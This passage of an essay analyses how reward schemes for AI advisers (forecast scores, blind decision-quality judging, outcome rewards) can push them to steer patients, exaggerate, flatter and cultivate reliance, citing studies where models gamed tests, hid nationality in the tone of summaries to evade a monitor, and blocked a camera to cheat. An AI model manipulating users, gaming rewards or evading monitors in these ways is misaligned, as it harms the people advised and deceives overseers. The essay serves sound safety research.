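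Making an outcome more predictable raises both systems' scores equally, so neither gains from steering the user. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the right incentives. Rewarding only the best forecaster would not work because, according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma (2026)*, winner-take-all contests encourage forecasters to make their predictions too extreme.

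Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition learned to steer the simulated user towards predictable options. Their accuracy across all options rose and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the reward for steering. However, the simulated user responded only to the numbers, and the proofs assume that both systems have the same information.

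Honest forecasts can still mislead if they cover the wrong outcomes. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) describe a user deciding whether to replace a software system. With four possible outcomes, from "exceeds target" to "major failure", the old system has an expected value of 7.6 and the new one 7.45. If an expert reports only the chances of success and failure, and the user treats the outcomes within each group as equally likely, she calculates 7.4 for the old system and 7.75 for the new one. She chooses the new system because the forecast leaves out its high risk of major failure.

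Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single expert list just the outcomes that matter for the decision. In their solution, one AI proposes a short list of outcomes, and a second AI may split them into finer ones. If the finer list changes the user's decision, the second AI gains and the first loses. For the blood-pressure drugs, the second AI could earn a reward by splitting "reaches the target" into "reaches the target and feels well" and "reaches the target but feels drowsy". In a variant, the first AI can respond with further detail, which protects it against a half-truth that changes the decision only temporarily.

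### When the adviser can also talk

These designs work best when the adviser can only supply numbers and lists. An adviser that talks with the user can also influence what she wants. Suppose drug A causes drowsiness and drug B doesn't. Given honest forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, the patient would take A, but over several weeks the adviser could persuade her that avoiding drowsiness matters most, so that she takes B. Every forecast was true, yet an adviser rewarded by the simple quadratic score has raised its expected score from 0.50 to 0.82. Chen and colleagues' lottery would remove this gain, because the expected score would no longer depend on which drug she prefers. Giving the adviser a share in the result could make the problem worse. Hudson notes that shares can fail when outcomes change the user's own values, since those values determine what the shares are worth.

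What the adviser says can also affect what happens after the patient chooses. An option such as "take drug A" doesn't specify how regularly she takes it. If a discouraging conversation leads her to skip doses, A's chance of success might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The adviser can then truthfully forecast 0.1 for both drugs. Under the lottery, its expected score rises from 1.32 to 0.82 + 0.82 = 1.64, so the lottery rewards it for making the better drug less likely to work. Hudson suggests describing options in more detail, which would help if the clinic could specify and enforce "take drug A every morning". But nobody can list every way a conversation might affect someone's behaviour.

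Competition protects against this only if the other forecaster also knows that the patient will skip doses. Then both forecast 0.1 for A and neither gains. If only the adviser knows, then by discouraging her it has created information that its rival lacks. The rival still forecasts 0.5 for A, and the adviser expects to outscore it by 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

An adviser might also influence the measurement by which developers score it, for example by telling a patient which blood-pressure reading to send in. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes letting advice affect the decision but not the evidence that determines the adviser's payment. Where this separation is imperfect, honesty remains the better policy as long as

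*m* > *D* + 2*L*ε.

Here *m* is how much more the adviser earns by being honest than by lying when the evidence is independent, and *D* is the most the adviser could gain from the decision itself. *L* is the range of possible payments, and ε is the largest distortion of the evidence, measured as a change in probability. If *m* is 0.4 points, *L* is 2 points and *D* is 0, the adviser still does better by being honest when ε is below 10 percentage points. Raising the payments can outweigh an adviser's stake in the decision, but it can't compensate for distorted evidence, because *m* and *L* grow together.

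Della Penna would also convert free-form advice into an official record of claims and forecasts, and count only that record as evidence. That may be enough for a company whose software decides from the record, but a patient would still read the whole message, including the persuasive parts. A clinic could prevent most of the manipulation described here by showing her only the official forecasts. But she would lose the explanation of why high blood pressure matters when she feels well, and the adviser would earn nothing for helping her understand the numbers.

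## Rewarding the quality of the decision instead of the result

An adviser that earns its reward only from forecasts has no reason to help a patient choose. Developers could instead reward it for recommending the option that was best given what could be known at the time, whatever happened afterwards. The usual measure of this decision quality is expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If one drug works for 80% of patients and another works for 60%, and they are otherwise the same, a patient who picks the first has chosen well even if it doesn't work for her.

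### Good decisions that turn out badly

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. When they asked eight of the students whether results ought to count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

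The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey repeated the experiment with bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

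Another of their experiments shows how the bias can favour the worse decision-maker. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. In one version, the classmate draws first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, and then from a deck that is half red. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the first deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

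These samples were small, but the effect is robust. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between the success and failure versions, and by 0.64 even among people who said that results shouldn't count. Telling people who rate an AI's advice to ignore the result is therefore a weak safeguard.

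### How many cases it takes to see past luck

Suppose one drug works for 80% of patients and another works for 60%. Recommending the first is sound advice, but it still fails one time in five. If one patient takes the first drug and another takes the second, there is a 32% chance that only the better drug works (0.8 × 0.4) and a 12% chance that only the worse one does (0.2 × 0.6). In the other 56% of cases, the two results are the same.

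To tell the drugs apart reliably, a clinic needs many patients. At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number per drug is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 80.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. By the same formula, a clinic would have to follow about 4,700 men in each group for ten years to detect the drug's effect in the Norwegian figures, a fall from 70 to 56 cases per 1,000 men.

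Training on outcomes averages out luck over many cases, but luck still slows learning, and for rare decisions a developer may never collect enough cases. More cases don't correct for persuasion, because if an exaggerated warning leads to better outcomes than a plain explanation, data from a million more patients would only make that difference more certain.

### A blind scoring procedure

A developer who wants to score decision quality could proceed in this order:

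1. Before the adviser says anything, record what is known: the patient's readings and history, the evidence about each treatment, and what she cares about.
2. Hide the result from whoever will judge the advice.
3. List the options, including doing nothing.
4. Have a judge, who may be a person or an AI model, estimate the chance of each result under each option and weigh the results by the patient's own goals.
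5. Compare the option that the adviser recommended with the best one on the list.

In symbols, the judge estimates the quality of each option *a* as

*Q*(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *I*) × *V*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible results *o*, *I* is the recorded information and *V*(*o*) is how much the patient values a result. If the adviser recommends *r*, its score is

*Q*(*r*) − max *Q*(*a*).

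This is zero for the best option and negative for any other.

Suppose the 80% drug makes half of its users drowsy, the 60% drug has no side effects, and 30% of patients reach their blood-pressure target with no drug. Two patients each value reaching the target at 100 points. One needs to be alert at work and counts drowsiness as a loss of 50 points, while the other is retired and counts it as a loss of 10.

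| Recommendation | Quality for the worker | Score | Quality for the retired patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger drug (80%) | 80 − 25 = 55 | −5 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 0 |
| Milder drug (60%) | 60 | 0 | 60 | −15 |
| No drug | 30 | −30 | 30 | −45 |

A reward based on blood pressure alone would favour the stronger drug for both of them.

The simplest way to hide the result is to score the advice on the day the adviser gives it, before there is a result. Scoring old cases is riskier, because an AI judge may already know what happened next. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models economic data from past months and asked them to predict which way things would go. Adding the date to otherwise identical data made all six of the 2026 models markedly more pessimistic about months of crisis than about calm ones, which suggests they were using what they knew about the period. Earlier research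 that Jia cites found that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work. Search tools can leak results too. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that gives the later price, although such leaks did not materially affect that system's measured performance.

No model's training data includes a private patient's blood pressure, so leaked outcomes matter less when judging advice to that patient than when judging advice about shares. But a judge might have information that regulators later withdrew a drug, and mark down an adviser for recommending it when it still looked safe.

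### Scoring the recommendation or scoring the message

The procedure scores the recommended option as if the patient had followed the advice. A developer could instead score the message *m* by what patients actually do after reading it:

Σ P(*a* | *m*) × *Q*(*a*).

The choice between these two scores largely determines what the adviser learns. Suppose 1,000 patients are all at high risk, and each gains 10 points by taking the drug and nothing by refusing it. Suppose also that the instruction "Take the drug" alone changes nobody's mind.

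| Message | Patients who take the drug | Score as if followed | Score by what patients do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the drug" | 300 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Plain explanation, recommending the drug | 420 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Exaggerated warning, recommending the drug | 500 | 10 | 5.0 |

Scoring advice as if patients always followed it removes the reward for persuasion, so the adviser gains nothing by frightening them. But the adviser also has no reason to explain its advice, because a correct recommendation gets full marks even if every patient ignores it. Scoring advice by what patients do rewards both good explanations and frightening warnings.

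This second score still improves on an outcome reward when patients differ. In the earlier count, the warning added 110 choices that people would endorse on reflection and 90 that they would not, while the plain explanation added 115 and 5. At +1 for each endorsed choice and −1 for each of the others, the explanation scores 110 and the warning 20. But the judge would have to know what each patient wants, and the adviser could still gain by frightening only the people for whom the drug is the better choice.

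Scoring advice by its results can reward exaggeration. In an experiment reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), people answered questions such as which period a painting came from, saw advice that was right about 80% of the time, and then revised their answers. (The "AI" advice was an average of other people's answers.) The researchers modelled how people respond to advice and used the model to adjust how confident the advice looked, without changing which answer it favoured. The adjustment meant to make people's final answers most accurate overstated the confidence, and it did improve their performance. Nobody had a motive to harm the participants, who earned more for being confident and right. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

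One compromise is to score the effect but restrict how the adviser can achieve it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, train an adviser to minimise the expected loss

*p* × *L*(advice) + (1 − *p*) × *L*(own judgment) + *α*

whenever it contradicts an expert. Here *p* is the estimated chance that the expert accepts the advice, *L* is the loss from acting on each judgment, and *α* is the cost of the time the expert spends on the disagreement. The formula favours convincing advice. But the adviser can't inflate its confidence, because the number it reports is the share of past cases in which the rule behind its advice was right.

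In one simulation, the adviser worked with a doctor who diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men but only 60% of women, and who was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. The adviser learned to give advice selectively, and its advice was more accurate and more confident. A good colleague might behave the same way, though all the people in these tests were simulated. The restriction would also be much harder to impose on an adviser that talks, because tone and emphasis can't be checked against a track record.

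A clinic could also score the recommendation as if the patient had followed it, and add a separate reward for how well she understands her choice. After reading the message, the patient might answer a few questions about how much the drug would help her and what its side effects are. The exaggerated warning would fail this test, because patients would overestimate their risk. An adviser could still learn to teach only what the questions cover, so the clinic would have to vary them.

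### Approval one step at a time

Rewarding good reasoning instead of good results has a longer history in AI, where it is called process-based supervision. For example, researchers training models on mathematics rewarded each step of a solution as well as the final answer. MONA, which withholds credit for events after the current step, goes further by also keeping results out of each step's score.

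Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest reward now plus all the reward expected later. MONA favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but must not look at what the action led to. An adviser trained this way can still learn long-term plans, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step.

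*MONA* reports three experiments, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The loan experiment is closer to advice. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always determined the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and its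 later decision relied on the difference. The MONA version didn't do this, and got about the best score possible without using nationality.

The researchers then had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, and they used the success of that decision, instead of the overseer's opinion, as the approval. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy acted on that cue. The trained model was in the position of an adviser rewarded for outcomes. It only wrote summaries, but it learned to steer the reader with wording that a monitor rated harmless.

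In the remaining experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. It could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released results for agents that used neural networks. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9% of runs.

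These agents had an overseer with perfect foresight, which no clinic has, so Heath trained an overseer from examples instead. With the best version, the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The low figure probably reflects too little training, since the agents had at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. It is still unclear how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer trained from examples.

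A doctor could read each of the blood-pressure adviser's messages and predict how useful it would be. These ratings would depend heavily on what the doctor looks for. A doctor who checks whether the recommendation is right and fairly explained will mark down the exaggerated warning, while one who cares only whether the patient will take his pills may prefer it.

MONA also limits what an adviser can discover, which was Silver and Sutton's objection to expert ratings. *MONA* largely accepts this limitation, and gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. The limitation is easier to accept in advice than in Go, because a patient usually needs reasons that she and her doctor can understand.

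### Feedback after a simulated result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *RLHS*. They blame bad advice on ratings that people give too early. A shopper who has just heard that a television has the 8K resolution she wants will rate the chatbot highly, even if the claim is false. Her rating depends on what she expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that. Liang and colleagues would therefore have evaluators rate the advice only after seeing a simulated result. After a simulated customer decides, another model simulates what follows, such as the customer learning that the television isn't 8K.

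The simulated result must not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the model that generates it isn't given the conversation. The chatbot then has no reason to distort the simulation, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that helped customers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. They scored a customer's choice from −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, through 0 for buying nothing, to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. With simulated customers, a model trained on immediate ratings earned nearly perfect ratings, but its customers' choices averaged −0.71. When the model was trained on ratings given after a partial simulated result, the choices averaged 0.18.

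They then ran a study with 200 people, using another pair of models:

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction at once (1–5) | Satisfaction after the result | Value of the choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence against training on immediate satisfaction, although the models were small and participants chose from a fixed list of questions.

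The method may work less well for medical advice, where luck affects the result more. Luck hardly mattered in this shop because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. If an evaluator sees one simulated patient for whom the 80% drug fails, outcome bias may lead her to mark down good advice. Developers could reduce this problem by showing her the results for 100 simulated patients. *RLHS* also scores advice by what the customer does with it. In the shop, honest answers were the most reliable way to get a customer to make a good purchase, but a chatbot that frightened a customer into buying the right product would have scored just as well.

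*MONA* responds directly to this proposal, arguing that feedback based on results will be less safe for very capable systems because they may reach those results through strategies nobody understands. Its loan experiment supports this concern. The two papers differ partly because they consider different evaluators. A customer's expectations are a poor basis for a reward because the chatbot has just shaped them. An independent doctor who knows the evidence is harder to mislead and can judge a message without waiting for a result.

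### When the judge is wrong

A persuasive message can still sway an independent judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges tend to favour an authoritative tone and fluent writing, and warns that models trained on their scores may learn to exploit these preferences. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as AI ones. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), an AI judge ranked the adviser that made the worst decisions highest. That adviser wrote fluently but recommended too many interventions. The finding comes from one family of judges on one task, and the researchers themselves defined which decisions were right.

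The blind procedure is a good defence because the judge values the options before seeing the adviser's message, so the message can't influence the estimates. But rewarding the adviser for explaining well still requires someone to read the message, and the procedure doesn't protect that reader from its influence.

Even a judge who never sees the message will make mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a reward into systematic exploitation. Suppose the judge overrates the stronger drug by 10 points. For the patient who needs to be alert at work, the drug's estimated quality rises from 55 to 65, above the milder drug's 60. The adviser will learn to recommend the stronger drug to every patient like her, and each recommendation will be 5 points worse than the alternative. Unlike bad luck, this error doesn't average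 out over many patients.

The adviser might also influence the information the judge receives. If it interviews the patient about her goals, it could ask leading questions until she says drowsiness doesn't bother her, which would make the most effective drug look best. Recording her goals before the conversation prevents this, much as path-specific objectives give no credit for changing what she wants. The judge should also draw up the list of options, since an adviser could improve its score by leaving out the best one.

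Calibrating the judge on past results creates a subtler problem, because its estimates can include the effects of an earlier adviser's influence. Suppose that adviser sent hourly texts to everyone on the stronger drug, and 80% of them reached the target. Without the texts, only 55% would have. A judge that learns from these records will estimate 80% even if it never sees the texts, and a proper scoring rule would reward that estimate because it accurately describes the records. The new adviser sends no texts, but it still learns to recommend the stronger drug to the retired patient. His true expected value is then 50 points, whereas the milder drug would have given him 60.

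False measurements would have the same effect. If patients learned to send in only their lowest readings, the judge would overrate whatever drug they were taking. *MONA* describes a similar risk for an overseer who relies on a prediction market. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so lead the overseer to approve the summary. Developers can avoid much of this by calibrating the judge on randomised trials with automatic measurements and no persuasive adviser. But trials leave out many kinds of patient, and few trials exist for decisions about careers or relationships.

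### Keeping results as an audit

Because the judge can be wrong in these ways, developers need an outside check on it, and results are the obvious one. Baron and Hershey object to letting a result change the verdict on a single decision when the evaluator already has all the relevant information. They accept that a bad result can be evidence that the decision-maker knew something the evaluator didn't, which is why it makes sense to investigate an accident, and that results improve the estimates for later decisions of the same kind.

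An audit can use results legitimately. The judge scores each recommendation blind, and the adviser learns only from those scores. Months later, auditors compare the judge's estimates with what happened to large groups of patients. If the judge gave the stronger drug an 80% chance of reaching the target, about 64 of 80 patients should reach it, and luck will rarely move the count by more than 7. If only 48 do, the judge may have overrated the drug, or the patients may not have understood how to take it. Auditors could also find that few patients follow the adviser's good recommendations, which the scores can't show because they assume every recommendation is followed.

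An audit of blood pressure would miss the exaggerated warning, because the warning's results look excellent. Auditors would also have to read a sample of messages and ask patients whether they regret their decisions.

Auditors must also be careful about how developers use the findings. If a company trains ten versions of its adviser and releases the one whose patients had the best results, it is again rewarding outcomes, this time through selection, and may release the version that frightens patients most. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection for their predictor. A safer audit would report how accurate the judge's estimates were, without ranking advisers by how many patients reached the target. Developers could then correct the judge with new evidence about the drugs and retrain the adviser on the judge's blind scores.

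## Trust and deference as a means to more reward

An adviser rewarded for results can get more reward without improving its recommendations if patients become more willing to follow them. Suppose the blood-pressure adviser sends 1,000 patients only the instruction "Take the drug", and 300 of them would take it anyway. If one in ten of the other 700 does whatever the adviser recommends, 370 people reach the target. If four in ten do, 580 people reach it, which is more than the 500 from the exaggerated warning, and the message contains nothing false.

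Reliance is the share of a user's behaviour that follows the adviser's messages without independent judgment. A single leaflet can't change reliance much, but an adviser that talks to someone every week can. Rewarding the adviser for outcomes favours whatever increases reliance.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Trusting a good adviser is often sensible. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies in which experts compared AI-written advice with the most popular advice on Reddit, and ranked the AI's higher overall and for effectiveness. People don't accept everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

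Trust in an adviser is warranted when it would fall if the advice got worse. An adviser can earn such trust by being right, admitting when it is unsure, and giving reasons that people can check. But it can also make a patient rely on it by praising her whenever she agrees, telling her that looking things up will only confuse her, or reminding her of her past mistakes. These methods make her more likely to follow the adviser's advice whether it is good or bad.

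In an invented example, 1,000 people each choose between two drugs, one of which suits them better. An adviser recommends the better drug to 800 of them and the worse one to 200. Anyone who rejects the recommendation takes the other drug.

| Who follows the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | People on the better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of those given good advice, 30% of those given bad | 640 | 60 | 780 |
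| 70% of both | 560 | 140 | 620 |
| Everyone | 800 | 200 | 800 |

In the top two rows, 700 people follow the advice, but the discerning group does much better, and an outcome reward reflects this (780 versus 620). However, the reward is highest when everyone obeys, because the discerning group rejects good advice 160 times and bad advice only 140 times. Training on this reward would therefore favour an adviser that weakens even fairly good judgment. Total obedience also works well only if the advice is mostly good. If half the recommendations were bad, the discerning group would still end up with 750 people on the better drug, while the obedient group would have only 500.

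### A model in which reliance grows

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models reliance as a quantity that the adviser's messages change. The paper challenges an assumption behind oracle AI, that a system which only talks is safe because people can ignore it. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route alone.

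The model runs in rounds. In each round the adviser sends a message, and the user follows it with probability ε, which is her current reliance. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Growth slows as reliance rises, because less of her behaviour is still independent. If her reliance is 20% and η is 0.01, it rises to 20.8% in a round with no fading. If reliance also fades by 5% a round, it falls to 19.8%.

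The adviser has two options in each round, which Oberman calls answering and cultivating. An answer is as helpful as possible and has no effect on reliance beyond letting it fade. A cultivating message is flattering or engaging in a way that builds dependence, but slightly less useful. The reward is the user's approval,

*q* + αε,

where *q* is her approval of the message's content and α is the extra approval that full reliance would add. Oberman assumes that a user who already defers to the adviser questions the same answer less and rates it higher. Cultivating lowers *q* by a cost *c*.

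### When building reliance pays

Cultivating is an investment. If the user starts with no reliance, one cultivating message costs *c* immediately and adds αη to her approval in the next round. It adds the same amount in every later round, or a shrinking amount if reliance fades. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor γ, the weight that the adviser's objective gives to a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. Cultivating pays when γ is above

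γ* = *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ)).

Oberman's example has a benefit α of 1, a cost *c* of 0.1, a growth rate η of 0.01 and no fading, which gives a discount factor threshold of 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains from one message total 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.09, which is less than the cost of 0.1. At 0.95, they total 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, which exceeds the cost, so the best policy is to cultivate.

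Each further message achieves less than the one before, so the adviser does best to cultivate at the start and stop once reliance reaches

ε̂ = 1 − *c*(1 − γ(1 − δ)) / (αηγ).

With a discount factor of 0.95, the adviser stops cultivating reliance after 64 rounds, when the user follows about 47% of its messages without thinking. With a factor of 0.99, it continues for 229 rounds and reaches about 90%. The formula is exact only when reliance doesn't fade. In every case with fading that Oberman computed, reliance settled below the level the formula gives, but the adviser never permanently stopped cultivating it because it had to replace what faded.

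Whether cultivating reliance increases the adviser's total reward also depends on the length of the relationship. Suppose reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round can raise reward in the 14 later rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, those gains are worth 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending the message. In a session of 16 rounds, they are worth 0.102, so the adviser gains by cultivating reliance. If a developer tested this adviser only in 15-round sessions, every answer they saw would be helpful.

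### When the reward is a result

Because Oberman's adviser is rewarded with approval, it gains from reliance even if its advice makes no difference to anyone. An outcome reward is different, and we can adapt the model to see how. Suppose a patient's own choices succeed with probability *u* and the adviser's recommendations succeed with probability *a*. The expected reward in a round is then

*u* + ε(*a* − *u*),

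so the adviser's advantage over the patient, *a* − *u*, replaces α. If she would do equally well alone, her reliance adds nothing. If the adviser's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and her own choices 60%, the benefit of full reliance falls from 1 to 0.1. With Oberman's other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.909 to 0.990. This is a real advantage of outcome rewards.

But an adviser rewarded for outcomes also loses less reward by cultivating trust and deference than one rewarded for approval. A less useful message lowers the approval of everyone who reads it, whereas worse advice lowers results only when somebody follows it. A new patient who doesn't yet rely on the adviser ignores its recommendations, so it can spend the first few weeks flattering her without losing reward. Flattery doesn't have to make the recommendation worse, either. "You obviously know how to look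 after yourself, so take the drug" recommends the same thing as "Take the drug".

The measured result may also differ from what the patient wants. For the patient who needs to be alert at work, the stronger drug is 20 percentage points more likely to achieve the target, but it would leave her worse off. If she defers to an adviser that recommends it, the adviser's expected reward rises by 0.2.

An adviser can also get people to rely on it more by becoming more accurate, as developers hope. I think this is most likely early in training, when its advice still has obvious faults. Once its advice is about as accurate as the medical evidence allows, flattering people and discouraging them from checking it may be the only ways left to get them to follow it more often.

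### A launch check, a cap and a reset

Oberman measures a user's loss by how much she can still guarantee herself, whatever the adviser recommends. In the main example, she values a hard task and would do it every round if left alone, but the adviser pushes an easier alternative. At 47% reliance, she can guarantee doing the hard task only 53% of the time. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would lower this guarantee just as much, because she could not resist if it changed its recommendations. Oberman counts the adviser's actual help separately and subtracts it from the loss.

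Oberman proves that the level of reliance at launch puts no useful limit on the later loss, since an adviser could start at zero and still reach 47% or 90%. Checking at launch that users follow little of the advice is therefore a weak safeguard. Checking that no single message can change their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows adds nothing, because every message passes that test however far reliance has grown. Inspecting messages for harmful recommendations may not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user was about to do anyway.

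A cap would keep reliance below a fixed level throughout the relationship. If each round is worth at most 1 point to the user, a cap of ε̄ limits the loss in what she can guarantee to

ε̄ / (1 − γ)².

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cap of 5%, the limit is 5 points out of a possible 10, so even a tight cap gives a weak guarantee. A cap also can't undo harm. If every message recommends something irreversible, such as selling a house, and the user has a 5% chance of following each one, there is a 92% chance that she has sold it after 50 messages. The adviser may also still gain by building reliance up to the cap. It isn't clear how a developer would enforce a cap, since nobody can directly set how much of her judgment a person gives up. A clinic could partly enforce one by requiring a doctor to decide every change of medication.

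Oberman's other safeguard is a periodic reset, which removes the incentive to build reliance instead of limiting its level. If reliance returns to zero every τ rounds and doesn't fade in between, cultivating gains nothing as long as

τ ≤ 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ.

In the example, the limit is about 15.6 rounds, so 15 is safe and 16 isn't. A reset doesn't prevent influence within a session, though. If an adviser cultivated trust anyway, 15 rounds could raise reliance from zero to 13%. If the reset lowered a trusting user's reliance only to 50%, it could reach 57% in the same number of rounds.

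Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but developers can wipe only the AI's memory, not the user's reliance on it. The experiment in *Tailored to you* suggests this is a serious problem. In it, 992 people talked with an AI about relationships every day for five days. One group's AI remembered nothing from the day before, while the others' used either earlier conversations or a survey about the participant. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close people found the AI more than this personalisation did. Deleting the AI's memory every night would probably leave much of their trust intact.

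Both safeguards also have drawbacks. A cap limits good advice along with bad, and a memory wipe makes a chronically ill patient explain her history again. Training that gives no credit for later rounds (a discount factor of zero), as in MONA, might have fewer drawbacks because it lets the adviser keep its memory. But it would stop developers from rewarding results that take six months to appear.

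### What the model leaves out

The most important thing Oberman's model leaves out is a user who reasons about what the adviser tells her. A driver who hears "turn left" may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. In the model, she either turns left or drives as if she had heard nothing. The model therefore leaves out most of what a plain explanation is for. Oberman acknowledges this and shows that a user who reasons from messages can guarantee herself at least as much as one who doesn't, so the model's limits on loss overstate how much she can lose. It is still unknown whether her guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows.

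The model also uses a single number for reliance, although someone may trust an AI about drugs and ignore it about her marriage. It holds her goals fixed, so it can't represent an adviser that changes what she wants. It leaves out the skills people lose when they stop using them, which neither a cap nor a reset would restore. Nobody has measured the benefit, cost and growth rate for a real adviser, so the 15-round figure is an illustration, not a recommended limit.

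### How far people defer

People act on an AI's advice after little contact. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

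Following the advice didn't improve people's well-being. That doesn't prove their trust was misplaced, because plenty of sound advice has no measurable effect on how someone feels two weeks later. People may also have exaggerated how closely they followed the advice. But if their reports are roughly accurate, an adviser can get most users to act without first building reliance over months.

Severe dependence is rare in ordinary use. In the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, severe dependence and severe deference to Claude as an authority each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Users who deferred to Claude mostly treated it as an expert or mentor, though some called it "Master". One group of very dependent users asked it about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with at least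 moderate dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

Sharma and colleagues call deference disempowering only when it distorts a person's beliefs, judgments or actions, since some deference is reasonable, such as children's deference to their parents. Signs of such distortion were more common where dependence and deference were more severe. This is only a correlation, and people in a crisis may both rely on an AI more and make more choices they regret. Users who asked Claude to make value judgments for them in ways that could distort their own rarely pushed back.

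Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so they can't show whether each person's reliance grew with use, as Oberman's model assumes. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have contributed, as may changes in who gave ratings or how openly people discussed their problems.

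### Flattery that builds trust

AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that are now old and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had agreed that the writer of a post about a personal conflict was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

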